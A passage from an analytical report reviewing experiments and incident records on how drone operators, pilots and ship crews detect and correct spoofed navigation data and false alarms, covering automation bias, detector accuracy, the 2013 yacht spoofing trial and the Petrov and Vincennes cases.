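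Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. On average, each person missed 1.8 of the eight attacks and sent home 1.1 drones that had nothing wrong with them. Participants scored above 80% in 47 of the 72 sessions, which means at most one mistake per session, since each had six or nine alerts. Twelve participants lost at least one drone. The researchers report this as 17% of participants, but 12 is 17% of the 72 sessions and a third of the participants.

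Supervising six drones instead of three had no measurable effect on how accurately participants judged the alerts, but average damage from the danger zones rose from 9.6 to 31.4 points. If these are totals for the whole fleet, as the definition of the measure implies, damage per drone rose from 3.2 to 5.2 points, and part of the increase reflects the larger fleet. The participants seem to have kept up with the alerts but neglected the routes. This was a fairly mild test of overload because alerts only increased from one every three minutes to one every two. The researchers did not test what happens when a jammer sets off alerts on all six drones at once.

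People who took longer over the alerts were less accurate (correlation of −0.375). The researchers concluded that early decisions are better, but difficult cases probably take longer and produce more mistakes, so hurrying the operators might not help. Experience with video games was associated with better detection. The two people who played daily made no mistakes, and seven of the 12 who lost drones did not play at all.

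Accuracy also depended on what the drone was flying over. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues analysed 641 checks from the experiment. People compared road patterns in 59% of the checks, with an error rate of 15%. The error rate was about 20% when they used changes in terrain, such as a coastline, and 19% when they used distinctive buildings. An operator whose drone is over open water or unbroken forest would have none of these features to compare.

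These results are good for people who had only a tutorial and one practice session, and trained crews might do better. But an alert prompted every check, so the experiment tested whether people can verify a suspected attack, not whether they would notice one without an alert. The attacks were abrupt, and the video was never falsified. The participants were not military crews and were not under fire.

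The experiment also did not test the effect of proximity, because everyone worked at the same kind of screen. Duke University's simulator can add noise and transmission delay to the video, which would allow a comparison of short and long links, but the researchers varied only the workload.

### What a verdict of "hacked" is worth

Suppose an operator has checked an alert and decided that the drone is hacked. The chance that this is correct depends on the operator's accuracy and also on how many of the alerts are real. Bayes' rule combines the two:

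P(attack, given a verdict of "hacked") = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of alerts that are real, h is the share of real attacks that operators recognise, and f is the share of false alarms that they mistake for attacks. In the Duke experiment, p was 8/15, h was 0.78 and f was 0.16, so operators were right about 85% of the time when they judged an alert to be a real attack.

Outside the laboratory, false alarms may be far more common. Suppose that only one alert in 100 is real and that operators are as accurate as before. Out of 10,000 alerts, operators recognise 78 of the 100 real attacks but also mistake 1,584 of the 9,900 false alarms for attacks. They send home 1,662 drones, of which only 78 were hacked, so about 5% of their "hacked" verdicts are right. The share of "not hacked" verdicts that are right rises from 77% to 99.7%.

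Accuracy might fall, because an operator who has just dismissed fifty false alarms may dismiss the next alert without opening the video.

Despite the 5% figure, the human check can be useful compared with sending a drone home at every alert. Compared with that rule, the operators in the experiment each avoided about 5.9 needless recalls and missed 1.8 attacks. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a needless recall. An armed drone that strikes the wrong village does far more harm than that. When one alert in 100 is real, however, operators avoid about 380 needless recalls for every attack they miss. The human check is therefore most useful where false alarms are common, but it may be safer to let the drone withdraw automatically and have the operator check afterwards if most alerts are real.

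### Choosing when to ask the operator

The Duke group went on to study how operators make the check and when they should make it. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (2019), Zhu, Cummings and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring unseen stages of a task from a sequence of visible actions. The operators had two dominant strategies, and correct detections did not differ significantly between them.

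Elfar and colleagues considered an attacker who makes only small changes, so that automatic detectors raise no alarm. For example, if the drone is meant to fly north, the attacker can divert it to the north-east or north-west but cannot turn it round. The drone must therefore choose a good moment to request a check.

They modelled the flight as a game on a map of 10 by 10 squares:

1. The drone chooses several moves, based on where it believes it is.
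2. The attacker changes where those moves really take it, which the drone cannot see.
3. The operator compares the video with the map.
4. If the operator judges correctly, the drone learns its true position and the game starts again from there.

A planning program searches for the route and the time of the check that give the best guaranteed result, whatever the attacker does. This requires predicting whether an operator could tell the true location from the false one. Elfar and colleagues therefore had people rate 100 pairs of map images for similarity, and trained a model to predict the ratings from roads, terrain and landmarks. The program can then prioritize routes on which a diverted drone's camera would show something clearly different from the map.

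In their example, the longer the drone waited, the lower the accuracy the program could guarantee, probably because the attacker had more chances to steer it over a similar-looking place. Checking too often would take up the operator's time, but the drone needed more than four checks on one flight to be guaranteed any chance of reaching its target against the worst possible attack. Searching eight moves ahead for a plan took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer, so a crew would have to do it before takeoff.

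When Elfar and colleagues tested the program's choices on people, those who had enough time agreed that the places along the safer route were harder to confuse with the target. A second group, who worked under tight time limits, showed no clear preference. They said they had mostly picked the upper of two images because they had no time to look at the lower one.

This approach would partly solve the problem of attacks that trigger no alert, since the operator would check at planned moments. But the guarantees come from a computer model that leaves out differences in skill and workload, and the people in the trial compared still images instead of flying missions.

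### Attacks without an alert

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on whether military operators notice a cyberattack unprompted. The study had 32 air force officers carry out eight simulated missions with an uncrewed ground vehicle. A separate program called Sentinel was supposed to warn them of cyberattacks, but in some missions it gave a false warning, and in others it gave no warning during a real attack.

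When the officers received false warnings, 95.3% of their responses were highly desirable. They did worse when an attack came without a warning. Many grew suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond. Gay and colleagues classed 21.9% of the responses as over-reliance on the system and 17.2% as less desirable. If these two groups do not overlap, about 61% of the responses were good. The officers had only one vehicle to think about in this simulation.

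More suspicious officers also performed worse overall, but the most confusing missions probably caused both the suspicion and the poor performance, so this does not show that suspicion is harmful. In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay found that an alert alone did not make operators suspicious, but could prompt them to search more widely for information, which might then make them suspicious. An alert may therefore be useful mainly because it makes the operator check a second source.

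The failure of an intelligent assistant can be harder to notice than that of a simpler device. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, people flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft with an autonomous crew member. The teams recovered better from failures of ordinary automation than from failures of this crew member. Possible explanations include that its abnormal behaviour was less obvious and that its human teammates trusted it too much.

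*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment designed around a harder case, in which the attacker may also falsify the operator's display to hide the attack. One pilot uses one or two small drones to search for wounded soldiers, and malicious software changes the drones' waypoints, the points they have to fly through. Sentinel again gives false warnings in some missions and misses real attacks in others.

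The design also covers the last step of correction, which is restoring safe action. The pilot may reload the original flight plan, steer by hand, land the drone, call in a replacement or ignore the warning. Each remedy has an estimated recovery time and quality, and the pilot can run tests before relying on it. Kim and colleagues drew on earlier work at the University of Virginia, where researchers found that operators without special preparation could not respond to a detected cyberattack in time or reliably choose a good remedy.

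*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Systems Engineering Research Center, 2020) describes the experiment that followed, with pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The hypothesis was that a pilot with Sentinel would choose better remedies than either would alone. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, so it is not yet evidence that people correct falsified displays.

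### Whether people defer to the machine

Automation bias would undermine the human check even when the operator has good evidence on the screen. The most recent experiment with future officers suggests that this bias can be fairly weak. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

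Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians did. The paper reports the rates as 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in its summary tables, but as 6.5% and 11.6% in its comparison of the groups. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets trust AI more appropriately, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing loses little by accepting advice. The civilians also took part three years earlier, in 2022, when most people had much less experience of AI.

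The cadets' response to how the source of the advice was described is more worrying for the correction of corrupted data. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the source had been extensively tested, but only 4.6% of the time when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration, and in ordinary use it makes sense to trust a tested system more. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Similarly, a navigation system's good test record does not show whether its output is correct during a spoofing attack, because the tests used genuine signals.

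Accurate automation can encourage automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better spoofing detectors could therefore make operators worse at catching the attacks the detectors miss.

Other experiments found people more willing to defer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation with uncertain images. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and people reversed their identifications when it disagreed. The robot had the same effect in the room as on a screen, though people trusted the most humanlike version slightly more.

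It is unclear how far such results apply to trained crews. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that showed no bias all used specialists working on tasks from their own field, and the few other studies with such specialists found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. Many of the remaining studies used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Drone crews are more like the specialists, but the specialists in these studies weren't facing an enemy who was trying to make the machine's output look plausible.

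### Attention over a two-hour mission

The Duke sessions were short, but real surveillance missions can last many hours. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours, with about two tasks a minute. In one task, software marked the tanks in a photograph that it classified as hostile, and the student had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse a strike. Friendly and hostile tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. The software's recommendations were right 87% of the time for half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

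With the less reliable software, students' accuracy stayed steady for the first 45 minutes and then declined for an hour. When accuracy was lowest, the effect size of the decline was about 2 (researchers usually call 0.8 large). Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. With the more reliable software, the decline was shorter and smaller. Students in both groups also left more tasks undone after the first 45 minutes.

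The students agreed with the software's strike recommendations too often at the start and too seldom by the end, although Wohleber et al. had expected fatigue to make them more dependent on the software. Wohleber et al. suggest that tired students ignored the advice because evaluating it had become one more chore. If that also happens with spoofing alerts, a tired operator might disregard a correct warning as easily as accept a false position.

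The students had no military training, and the software made ordinary mistakes instead of passing on an enemy's false data. Still, they were formally in the loop for every strike and kept the same authority as their judgment got worse. Shorter shifts are an obvious remedy, and giving operators something to do may be another. Wohleber et al. describe an earlier drone simulation in which attention to threat warnings declined within about half an hour, and a follow-up in which the decline disappeared once participants could destroy the threats they found.

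### What automatic detectors catch and miss

Automatic detectors don't get tired, and some of them now score very well. Most older detectors compare each satellite fix with a predicted position, like the running-total test described earlier. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors*, compared three such tests with their own program, QUADFormer, which learns the patterns that attacks leave in the same differences. They used the F1 score:

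F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of attacks the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. The older tests scored between 0.62 and 0.76, and QUADFormer scored between 0.91 and 0.94. After an alert, QUADFormer's drone stops using the satellite receiver and navigates by camera and inertial sensors until the signal is safe again. Wang and colleagues consider those sensors more secure because they sit inside the drone, though an enemy can still deceive the camera.

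Researchers at East Texas A&M University tested GPS spoofing detection on records of 96 real flights, 42 of them normal and 54 under controlled spoofing (Harrison, 2026, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*). Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, and others gave it false coordinates that changed over time. The team ignored the satellite data and looked only at the drone's movements, such as its speed and direction, for signs that it was reacting to a false position.

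The team compared eight AI models and reserved 22 complete flights for the final test. Models already trained on large collections of other time-series data performed best. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5%, apparently on the F1 measure, using only ten consecutive readings. The team has not yet run the detector during a flight, and a good average score may hide weak results on the slowest attacks.

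A third kind of detector monitors the network. Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* describes an Australian system for stopping attacks in which an intruder gets between a robot and its controller. On a replica of a US Army ground vehicle, the system stopped 99% of attacks, with a false alarm rate below 2%.

These scores come from different tests, so they do not show which method is best. It is more useful to compare what each method fails to detect, which depends on what it compares.

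| Method | Evidence it uses | Attacks it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in the Duke experiment | Video against map | Falsified video; diversion to a similar-looking place; attacks with no alert, unless checks are scheduled |
| Older statistical tests in Wang and colleagues | Satellite fix against predicted position | Slow drift that stays within normal error |
| QUADFormer | Learned patterns in the same differences | Drift too small to leave a pattern; deception of the camera it falls back on |
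| East Texas A&M detector | The drone's movements | Gentle diversions that look like normal flight |
| Australian network detector | Data traffic to and from the vehicle | False satellite signals, decoys and other deception that leaves the network untouched |

None of the scores covers attacks that deceive the camera, which would also defeat the Duke operators. University of Michigan ARC plans to simulate physical and digital attacks on a vehicle's perception while human operators try to respond. This project with the US Army, *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, began in 2025.

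High scores also depend on how common attacks are in the test. More than half of the East Texas A&M flights were under attack, much like the alerts in the Duke experiment. Suppose precision and recall were both 97.5% and half of the test sequences were abnormal. The detector would raise a false alarm for one normal sequence in 40. If recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same but only one sequence in 100 were abnormal, about 28% of the alerts would be real, by Bayes' rule.

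An operator with the Duke participants' accuracy could then check each alert against the video. If the operator's errors were independent of the detector's, the operator's verdict of "hacked" would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 28% for the detector's alerts alone. But the extra step would also miss some real attacks. The detector catches 97.5% of them and the operator would confirm 78% of those, so together they would catch 76%.

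## Experiments with pilots and ship crews on board

Pilots in a cockpit and officers on a ship's bridge can see their surroundings directly and read their instruments without a radio link, so if proximity helps people notice false data, these crews should benefit most. Researchers have tested how pilots and crews respond to false data in simulators and, in one case, on a real yacht. The participants were not under fire, and most were civilians, so the experiments can show how being in a cockpit or on a bridge might help, but not how people perform near a battle.

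### Noticing an anomaly and finding its cause

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, put 30 student pilots in a simulator of a Cessna 172, a small single-engined aircraft. Each student made three short flights in Florida, during which a script falsified some of the cockpit readings without setting off an alarm:

- On the first flight, false distances, times and headings drew the aircraft towards the wrong airport.
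- On the second, an approach to Tampa, a false heading led towards the neighbouring runway and the display overstated the speed.
- On the third, shortly after take-off, the speed reading dropped to zero.

The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. The seven beginners averaged 52 seconds, the 14 students with a private licence 47, and the nine with a commercial licence or instructor rating 42.

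Durieux and colleagues call this effect of experience highly significant, but their test appears faulty. Their published statistic (F = 221.90) is exactly the result of comparing the group numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, as if both were measurements. This test ignores how much individual pilots differed, so the ten-second gap could be due to chance. A separate test found that less experienced students more often followed the false data or lost control of the situation (p = 0.005), though the paper does not give the success rates.

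All 30 students seemed to assume at first that the anomaly came from a failed radio or navigation instrument, and those who reacted quickly did not always diagnose it correctly. The more experienced students were more likely to radio for help when unsure.

Durieux and colleagues link the wrong diagnoses to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a pilot who sees the speed drop to zero may suspect the engine, start the engine-failure procedure and overlook the rev counter, which shows the engine is running normally. Confirmation bias was the most common of the four biases they looked for, and about equally common at every level of experience. The other three (overconfidence in the satellite data, fixation on a few displays and attachment to the original plan) became less common with experience.

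The evidence for confirmation bias is weak, however. A single analyst marked each bias as present or absent from the student's behaviour, and starting the wrong procedure could count as a sign of bias, so it is hard to tell biased reasoning from an honest mistake. Durieux and colleagues treat the results as exploratory. An instrument fault was also a sensible first guess, because a real Cessna measures its airspeed from air pressure and false satellite signals would not make that reading drop to zero.

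The experiment provides little evidence about the value of a window. On the approach to Tampa, the researchers set bad weather so that students could not check their speed and heading against the ground. On the first flight, students could find the error without looking outside, because the simulator could not falsify the moving map on a second screen. In a real attack, that map would probably be wrong too. The researchers timed how long students looked at each group of instruments, but not how long they looked outside.

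The test also had no air traffic control or backup systems that might have raised an alarm. A controller with radar could have told a student that the aircraft was off course. Their absence made the test harder than real flying, though the accurate map made it easier.

### What a warning adds

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) tested whether a warning helps pilots find the right explanation for false data. They recruited 22 pilots with between 140 and 23,000 flight hours and told them the study was about cockpit design. The false data came from a radio beacon on the ground instead of a satellite.

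The pilots flew towards the beacon by hand and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching it. A needle on the instrument panel pointed to the beacon. For half of the pilots, the needle swung 180 degrees when they were still 8 miles away, as it normally does when an aircraft passes over a beacon. A pilot who believed the needle would conclude that the turn was overdue and make it immediately, several miles too early.

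Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, an air traffic controller told the pilot that the aircraft might be under cyberattack, but did not name the affected system and allowed no further radio contact. For pilots whose beacon was working normally, this was a false alarm. Gontar and colleagues excluded one pilot, which left the following results:

| Condition | Correct turns | Average workload, as rated by pilots (0 to 100) |
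|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 11 of 11 | 24 |
| No attack, false warning | 8 of 11 | 37 |
| Attack, correct warning | 7 of 10 | 42 |
| Attack, no warning | 4 of 10 | 49 |

With a correct warning, three more pilots turned at the right place, but a false warning led three others to turn too early. Neither difference was statistically significant. If these rates held for larger groups, a warning would raise the success rate by 30 percentage points during an attack and lower it by 27 points when there was no attack. Warnings would have to be correct about 48% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. The previous section showed that spoofing alerts may be correct far less often than that in ordinary use.

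The attack also drew pilots' attention away from flying. In the 25 seconds after the needle swung, pilots who had not been warned spent 35% of their viewing time on the instruments for speed, height and attitude (the tilt of the aircraft), compared with 60% for pilots who had neither an attack nor a warning. A false warning without an attack reduced the figure to 39%. People on board have to keep the aircraft safe while they work out which data is false. Gontar and colleagues made this harder than usual by disconnecting the autopilot.

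The pilots could have checked the needle against other beacons or descended below the cloud to look at the ground. Gontar and colleagues report that the pilots did not consider a cyberattack when they tried to explain the problem. Afterwards, the pilots wanted to know which components an attack affected and its possible consequences. Gontar and colleagues therefore recommend alarms that identify the affected system and show how certain the threat is.

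The researchers deliberately chose a problem hard enough that about half of the pilots would fail, so the failure rate of six in ten without a warning does not indicate how often such an attack would work in practice. Random assignment happened to give the attack group far more experience, an average of about 6,060 flight hours against 950, but this evidently did not make the false signal easy to recognise.

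### Obeying false alarms and switching them off

A pilot can also recognise false data and still be unable to ignore it. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) tested 30 professional pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320, a common airliner. They knew the study concerned cyberattacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when. After a practice flight, each pilot flew the same half-hour route three times, with a different attack each time.

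One attack falsified the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The false beam led to a point about two kilometres too far along the runway, so the aircraft was 107 metres too high on the approach. No alarm sounded, but all 30 pilots noticed a problem. Four corrected their height by eye and landed, and the other 26 broke off the approach.

The pilots could check their approach by eye, using lights beside the runway that appear red or white depending on the angle of approach. A false radio beam cannot affect these lights. Many pilots found the problem hard to identify until the lights came into view. Those who broke off the approach did so at an average height of 930 feet, only a little more than a minute before touchdown. Some pilots remarked that poor visibility would have made the attack much harder to detect.

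The pilots then had to decide which guidance they could still trust. Eight worked out that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the landing system's left-right guidance. Six landed by eye. Nine switched to a satellite navigation approach, two asked controllers to guide them by radar, and one used a radio beacon. All of these choices avoided the false beam, but an enemy who was also spoofing satellite signals could have misled the nine who relied on them.

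The other two attacks caused false alarms. In one, the ground proximity system sounded a "pull up" warning when the aircraft was about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach. Twenty pilots climbed away, many of them automatically, as they were trained to. Ten landed despite the alarm, and seven of these had recognised it as false. By the end of the exercise, 12 pilots had switched the system off.

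The third attack made non-existent aircraft appear on the collision avoidance system, which ordered the pilot to climb or descend. Most pilots realised the aircraft were false. Some noted that air traffic control could not see them, or that they would normally receive one such order a year at most. However, the rules require pilots to obey, and on average they followed more than four orders before reducing the system's sensitivity. In the end, 15 pilots chose a setting that shows nearby traffic without giving orders, 11 switched the system off, and four left it fully on.

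The needless manoeuvres carried risks. A sudden climb can bring an aircraft close to others and set off their alarms, or injure passengers not wearing seatbelts. Six pilots made further changes of height or course to escape the false traffic, and two returned to the departure airport (the paper's discussion of costs lists four diversions). Smith and colleagues cite an official British estimate that a diversion costs an airline between £10,000 and £80,000. Breaking off a landing and trying again costs about $216 in fuel for a Boeing 737, at the 2019 prices they used.

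Switching off a safety system may do more harm in the long run. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier et al., 2019), evidently an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 38% of cases. This matches the 23 out of 60 flights in which pilots switched off one of the two alarm systems. Most of those who switched off the ground alarm were sure of their position over flat terrain, so their choice was reasonable at the time. But a pilot who leaves the alarm off gets no warning from it if the aircraft later comes too close to a mountain. An attacker could therefore use obvious false alarms to get the crew to switch off a working system.

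The pilots probably suspected an attack sooner than they would have in normal service, because they knew what the study was about. They also flew alone, on gaming computers with general-purpose controls, and only four said the set-up did not limit them. A second pilot might have checked the instruments while the first flew.

### A yacht in open water

A direct view helped the airline pilots because they could compare the runway lights with the false beam. A crew in open water may have no similar reference. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* describes how Bhatti and Humphreys used a portable spoofer to take a 65-metre yacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*, off course in June 2013. The trial took place about 30 miles off the coast of Italy, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013).

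The spoofer was on board. It received the real satellite signals at the back of the yacht and sent false ones to the navigation antennas above the bridge. The attack worked as follows:

1. The false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways at 0.5 metres a second, which could pass for the effect of an ocean current.
2. The captain steered to bring the position on the display back towards the planned route, which took the real yacht off the route in the opposite direction.
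3. Once the error reached 200 metres, the spoofer increased the false drift to 2 metres a second.
4. At 700 metres, the false drift stopped. The real yacht then followed a track parallel to the one on the display.

The yacht was travelling at about 15 knots, or 7.7 metres a second. At that speed, correcting for a sideways drift of 0.5 metres a second takes a heading change of less than 4 degrees, which would look like an ordinary correction for current. At that rate of drift, the error can reach 200 metres in about seven minutes. The captain was attentive, and his repeated corrections took the yacht off its intended course.

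The captain had agreed to the trial, so it does not show whether an unsuspecting crew would have noticed the attack. But it shows how few ways the crew had to check the ship's reported position. Bhatti and Humphreys estimate that a ship's radar can detect the shore from at most 20 kilometres, and the Italian coast was more than twice as far away. The crew also could not tell where the ship was by looking at open water.

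Bhatti and Humphreys also tested whether a computer could have detected the attack. Their program compared the satellite position with the yacht's compass heading and an assumed speed, because the speed sensor was not working. It ran this check every 250 seconds. The program missed the slow stage with all five starting times they tried, but with four of them it caught the fast stage before the error reached 700 metres. The researchers doubt that any program using a ship's usual navigation sensors could catch such a slow attack in time.

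Closer to land, a crew can compare radar echoes from the coast and buoys with the chart. Bhatti and Humphreys consider this a much better defence, but tides, coarse charts and radar errors often cause mismatches even in normal conditions. Many crews therefore do not trust the comparison, or do not make it at all. Position reports from other ships are a poor substitute because they also depend on satellites and are easy to falsify.

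### Navy crews entering a harbour

*PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions* (Castro, Conceição and Campaniço Cavaleiro, 2022) reports a simulator study of six Portuguese Navy bridge teams, 42 people in all. PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing. Each team steered a ship into the port of Lisbon, where a crew has many landmarks. Satellite navigation worked normally on the first leg, a spoofer falsified it on the second, and a jammer blocked it on the rest.

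Five of the six teams detected the spoofing within three minutes, three of them immediately. The sixth took nine minutes, long enough for a ship travelling at 10 knots to cover almost three kilometres. These are good results for detecting a false position, but the task made detection easier than it was for the yacht. The navy's standard method for entering a harbour in good visibility is to measure bearings to landmarks, so the teams were already using an independent channel. The false position was also 600 metres from the true one, which is much easier to notice than a slow drift, and the equipment raised alarms.

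Detecting the error did not ensure that teams kept to the route. On average, they strayed slightly further from it during the attacks than before, and some strayed more than 100 yards further. Three teams did as well as before or better. In the two most successful teams, an operator stayed at the electronic chart and updated the ship's position from bearings to landmarks. Other teams recognised that one source was false, but their operators used the chart less often or abandoned it, although it could still have worked with accurate data.

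Some teams also kept using the positions that other ships transmitted, although these depend on satellite navigation. Every team had correctly identified this dependence in a questionnaire. Castro and colleagues suggest that habit, or concentration on the immediate task, may have kept people from using what they knew. If so, crews may need to practise working without vulnerable systems, as well as learning which systems are vulnerable.

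The two best teams had also completed a full training programme most recently, which Castro and colleagues consider a possible reason for their success. This is plausible, but the researchers looked at many characteristics of only six teams, so some were bound to match the results by chance. All the teams also faced the attacks in the same order, so the effects of spoofing and jamming are hard to separate from those of practice and the different parts of the route. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical significance.

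Staffing may matter as much as location. In Lisbon, about seven people looked after one ship, dividing the work of taking bearings, watching the radar and updating the chart. In the Duke University experiment with remote operators, one person looked after as many as six drones.

### Whether being on board made the difference

The results do not show whether people on board perform better than remote operators. After an alert, the Duke participants recognised 78% of real attacks by comparing video with a map, while seven of the ten warned pilots in Gontar and colleagues' experiment turned correctly during an attack. These figures cannot be compared directly because the pilots had a different task, were flying by hand, and received a vaguer warning.

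The results without an alert are just as hard to compare. All 30 pilots noticed the false glideslope, but they expected some kind of cyberattack and eventually saw the runway lights. Only four of ten unwarned pilots resisted the false beacon, but cloud hid the ground and they had no reason to suspect an attack. Both groups were in a cockpit, so being on board cannot explain the large difference between them. The difference probably has more to do with what the pilots expected and could see.

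None of these experiments varied the operator's location alone. Durieux and colleagues hid the outside view on one of their three flights, but that flight also had a different route and different false readings. A fair test would give equally trained people the same aircraft, authority and false data, and would change one part of proximity at a time. One group could fly in a cockpit with a clear view, a second in the same cockpit with the windows covered, and a third from a remote desk with the same instruments. Comparing the first two groups would show the value of a direct view, and comparing the last two would show whether being in the cockpit helps in any other way. Researchers could then give the remote group live video, with and without a transmission delay, to see how well a camera can replace a direct view.

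Such a test should score the three steps of correction separately. To inform decisions about weapons, it would also need a targeting task, because the pilots and sailors in these experiments only had to work out where they were. A crew above a target can still misidentify it, as the crew of an American AC-130 gunship did when they attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

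## Incident records: when people caught, missed or added errors

Investigations of real incidents show how people handled wrong data with live weapons rather than in experiments. Few of these incidents were cyberattacks. In most of the well-known cases, the errors came from sunlight on a sensor, badly chosen software settings, or an operator who reported the opposite of what the screen showed, rather than from an enemy falsifying the data. These cases are still useful evidence about correction, but an enemy will try to make false data plausible, whereas a malfunction produces plausible data only by chance.

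### A distant officer who doubted the computer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability "highest". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that the rules required him to rely on the computer. Instead, he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

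Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, the sun and the missile fields in Montana were in line at the time. High clouds could have reflected enough sunlight into the infrared sensors to imitate the hot gases of a rocket. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits the Soviet response. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, so that two satellites always watched the missile fields from very different angles. The same reflection could not reach both, so the system now had a second, independent source of data, which Petrov had lacked.

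Petrov's checks helped him less than the popular story suggests. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, readings from other satellites agreed with the alarm, and bad weather prevented a visual check. Radar operators told him they saw no missiles, but this was weak evidence at first. Soviet ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so for the first several minutes the radars would have shown nothing even if the missiles were real.

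His better evidence was what he knew about the enemy and the machine, which didn't depend on being near Montana. He expected a real American attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He had also spent weeks debugging the main computer and was suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly.

Chatham House estimates that Petrov had between eight and 15 minutes to judge the alarm, far longer than most air defence crews get. He later put the odds that it was false at 50-50. His judgment was sound, but one correct decision at those odds cannot show that officers in his position are reliable, and he believed that his colleagues would have reported an attack.

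It is also doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war single-handedly. Several levels of command stood above him, and Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have reached the General Staff automatically. Soviet forces probably planned to launch only once an attack was under way, so a confirmed warning would more likely have led to a preliminary order to make the forces ready to fire than to a launch. Most of what is known about that night comes from Petrov's own interviews.

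Less than four weeks earlier, according to Chatham House, Soviet radar operators were tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft when its path crossed that of a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed off course. The operators lost the reconnaissance aircraft and followed the airliner instead. A fighter pilot flew behind the airliner and reported flashing lights, which a spy plane would have little reason to show. His report gave the controllers on the ground information independent of the radar, but they did not take it as a warning, and he obeyed their order to fire. All 269 people on board the airliner died.

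### Accurate data that a crew misread

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The cruiser's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook it for an F-14 fighter.

The ship's air defence system, Aegis, recorded its own measurements and the buttons the operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could therefore compare what the sensors measured with what people reported. It found that the sensor data was accurate. The main events took seven minutes:

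1. Radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, just after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared.
2. An operator received an identification code that Iranian F-14s used. His equipment was still pointed at the area around the airport, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. It never appeared again, while the airliner's civilian code did.
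3. The captain, William Rogers, heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had permission to engage at 20 miles but waited.
4. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was in fact climbing above 12,000 feet.
5. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner about eight miles away.

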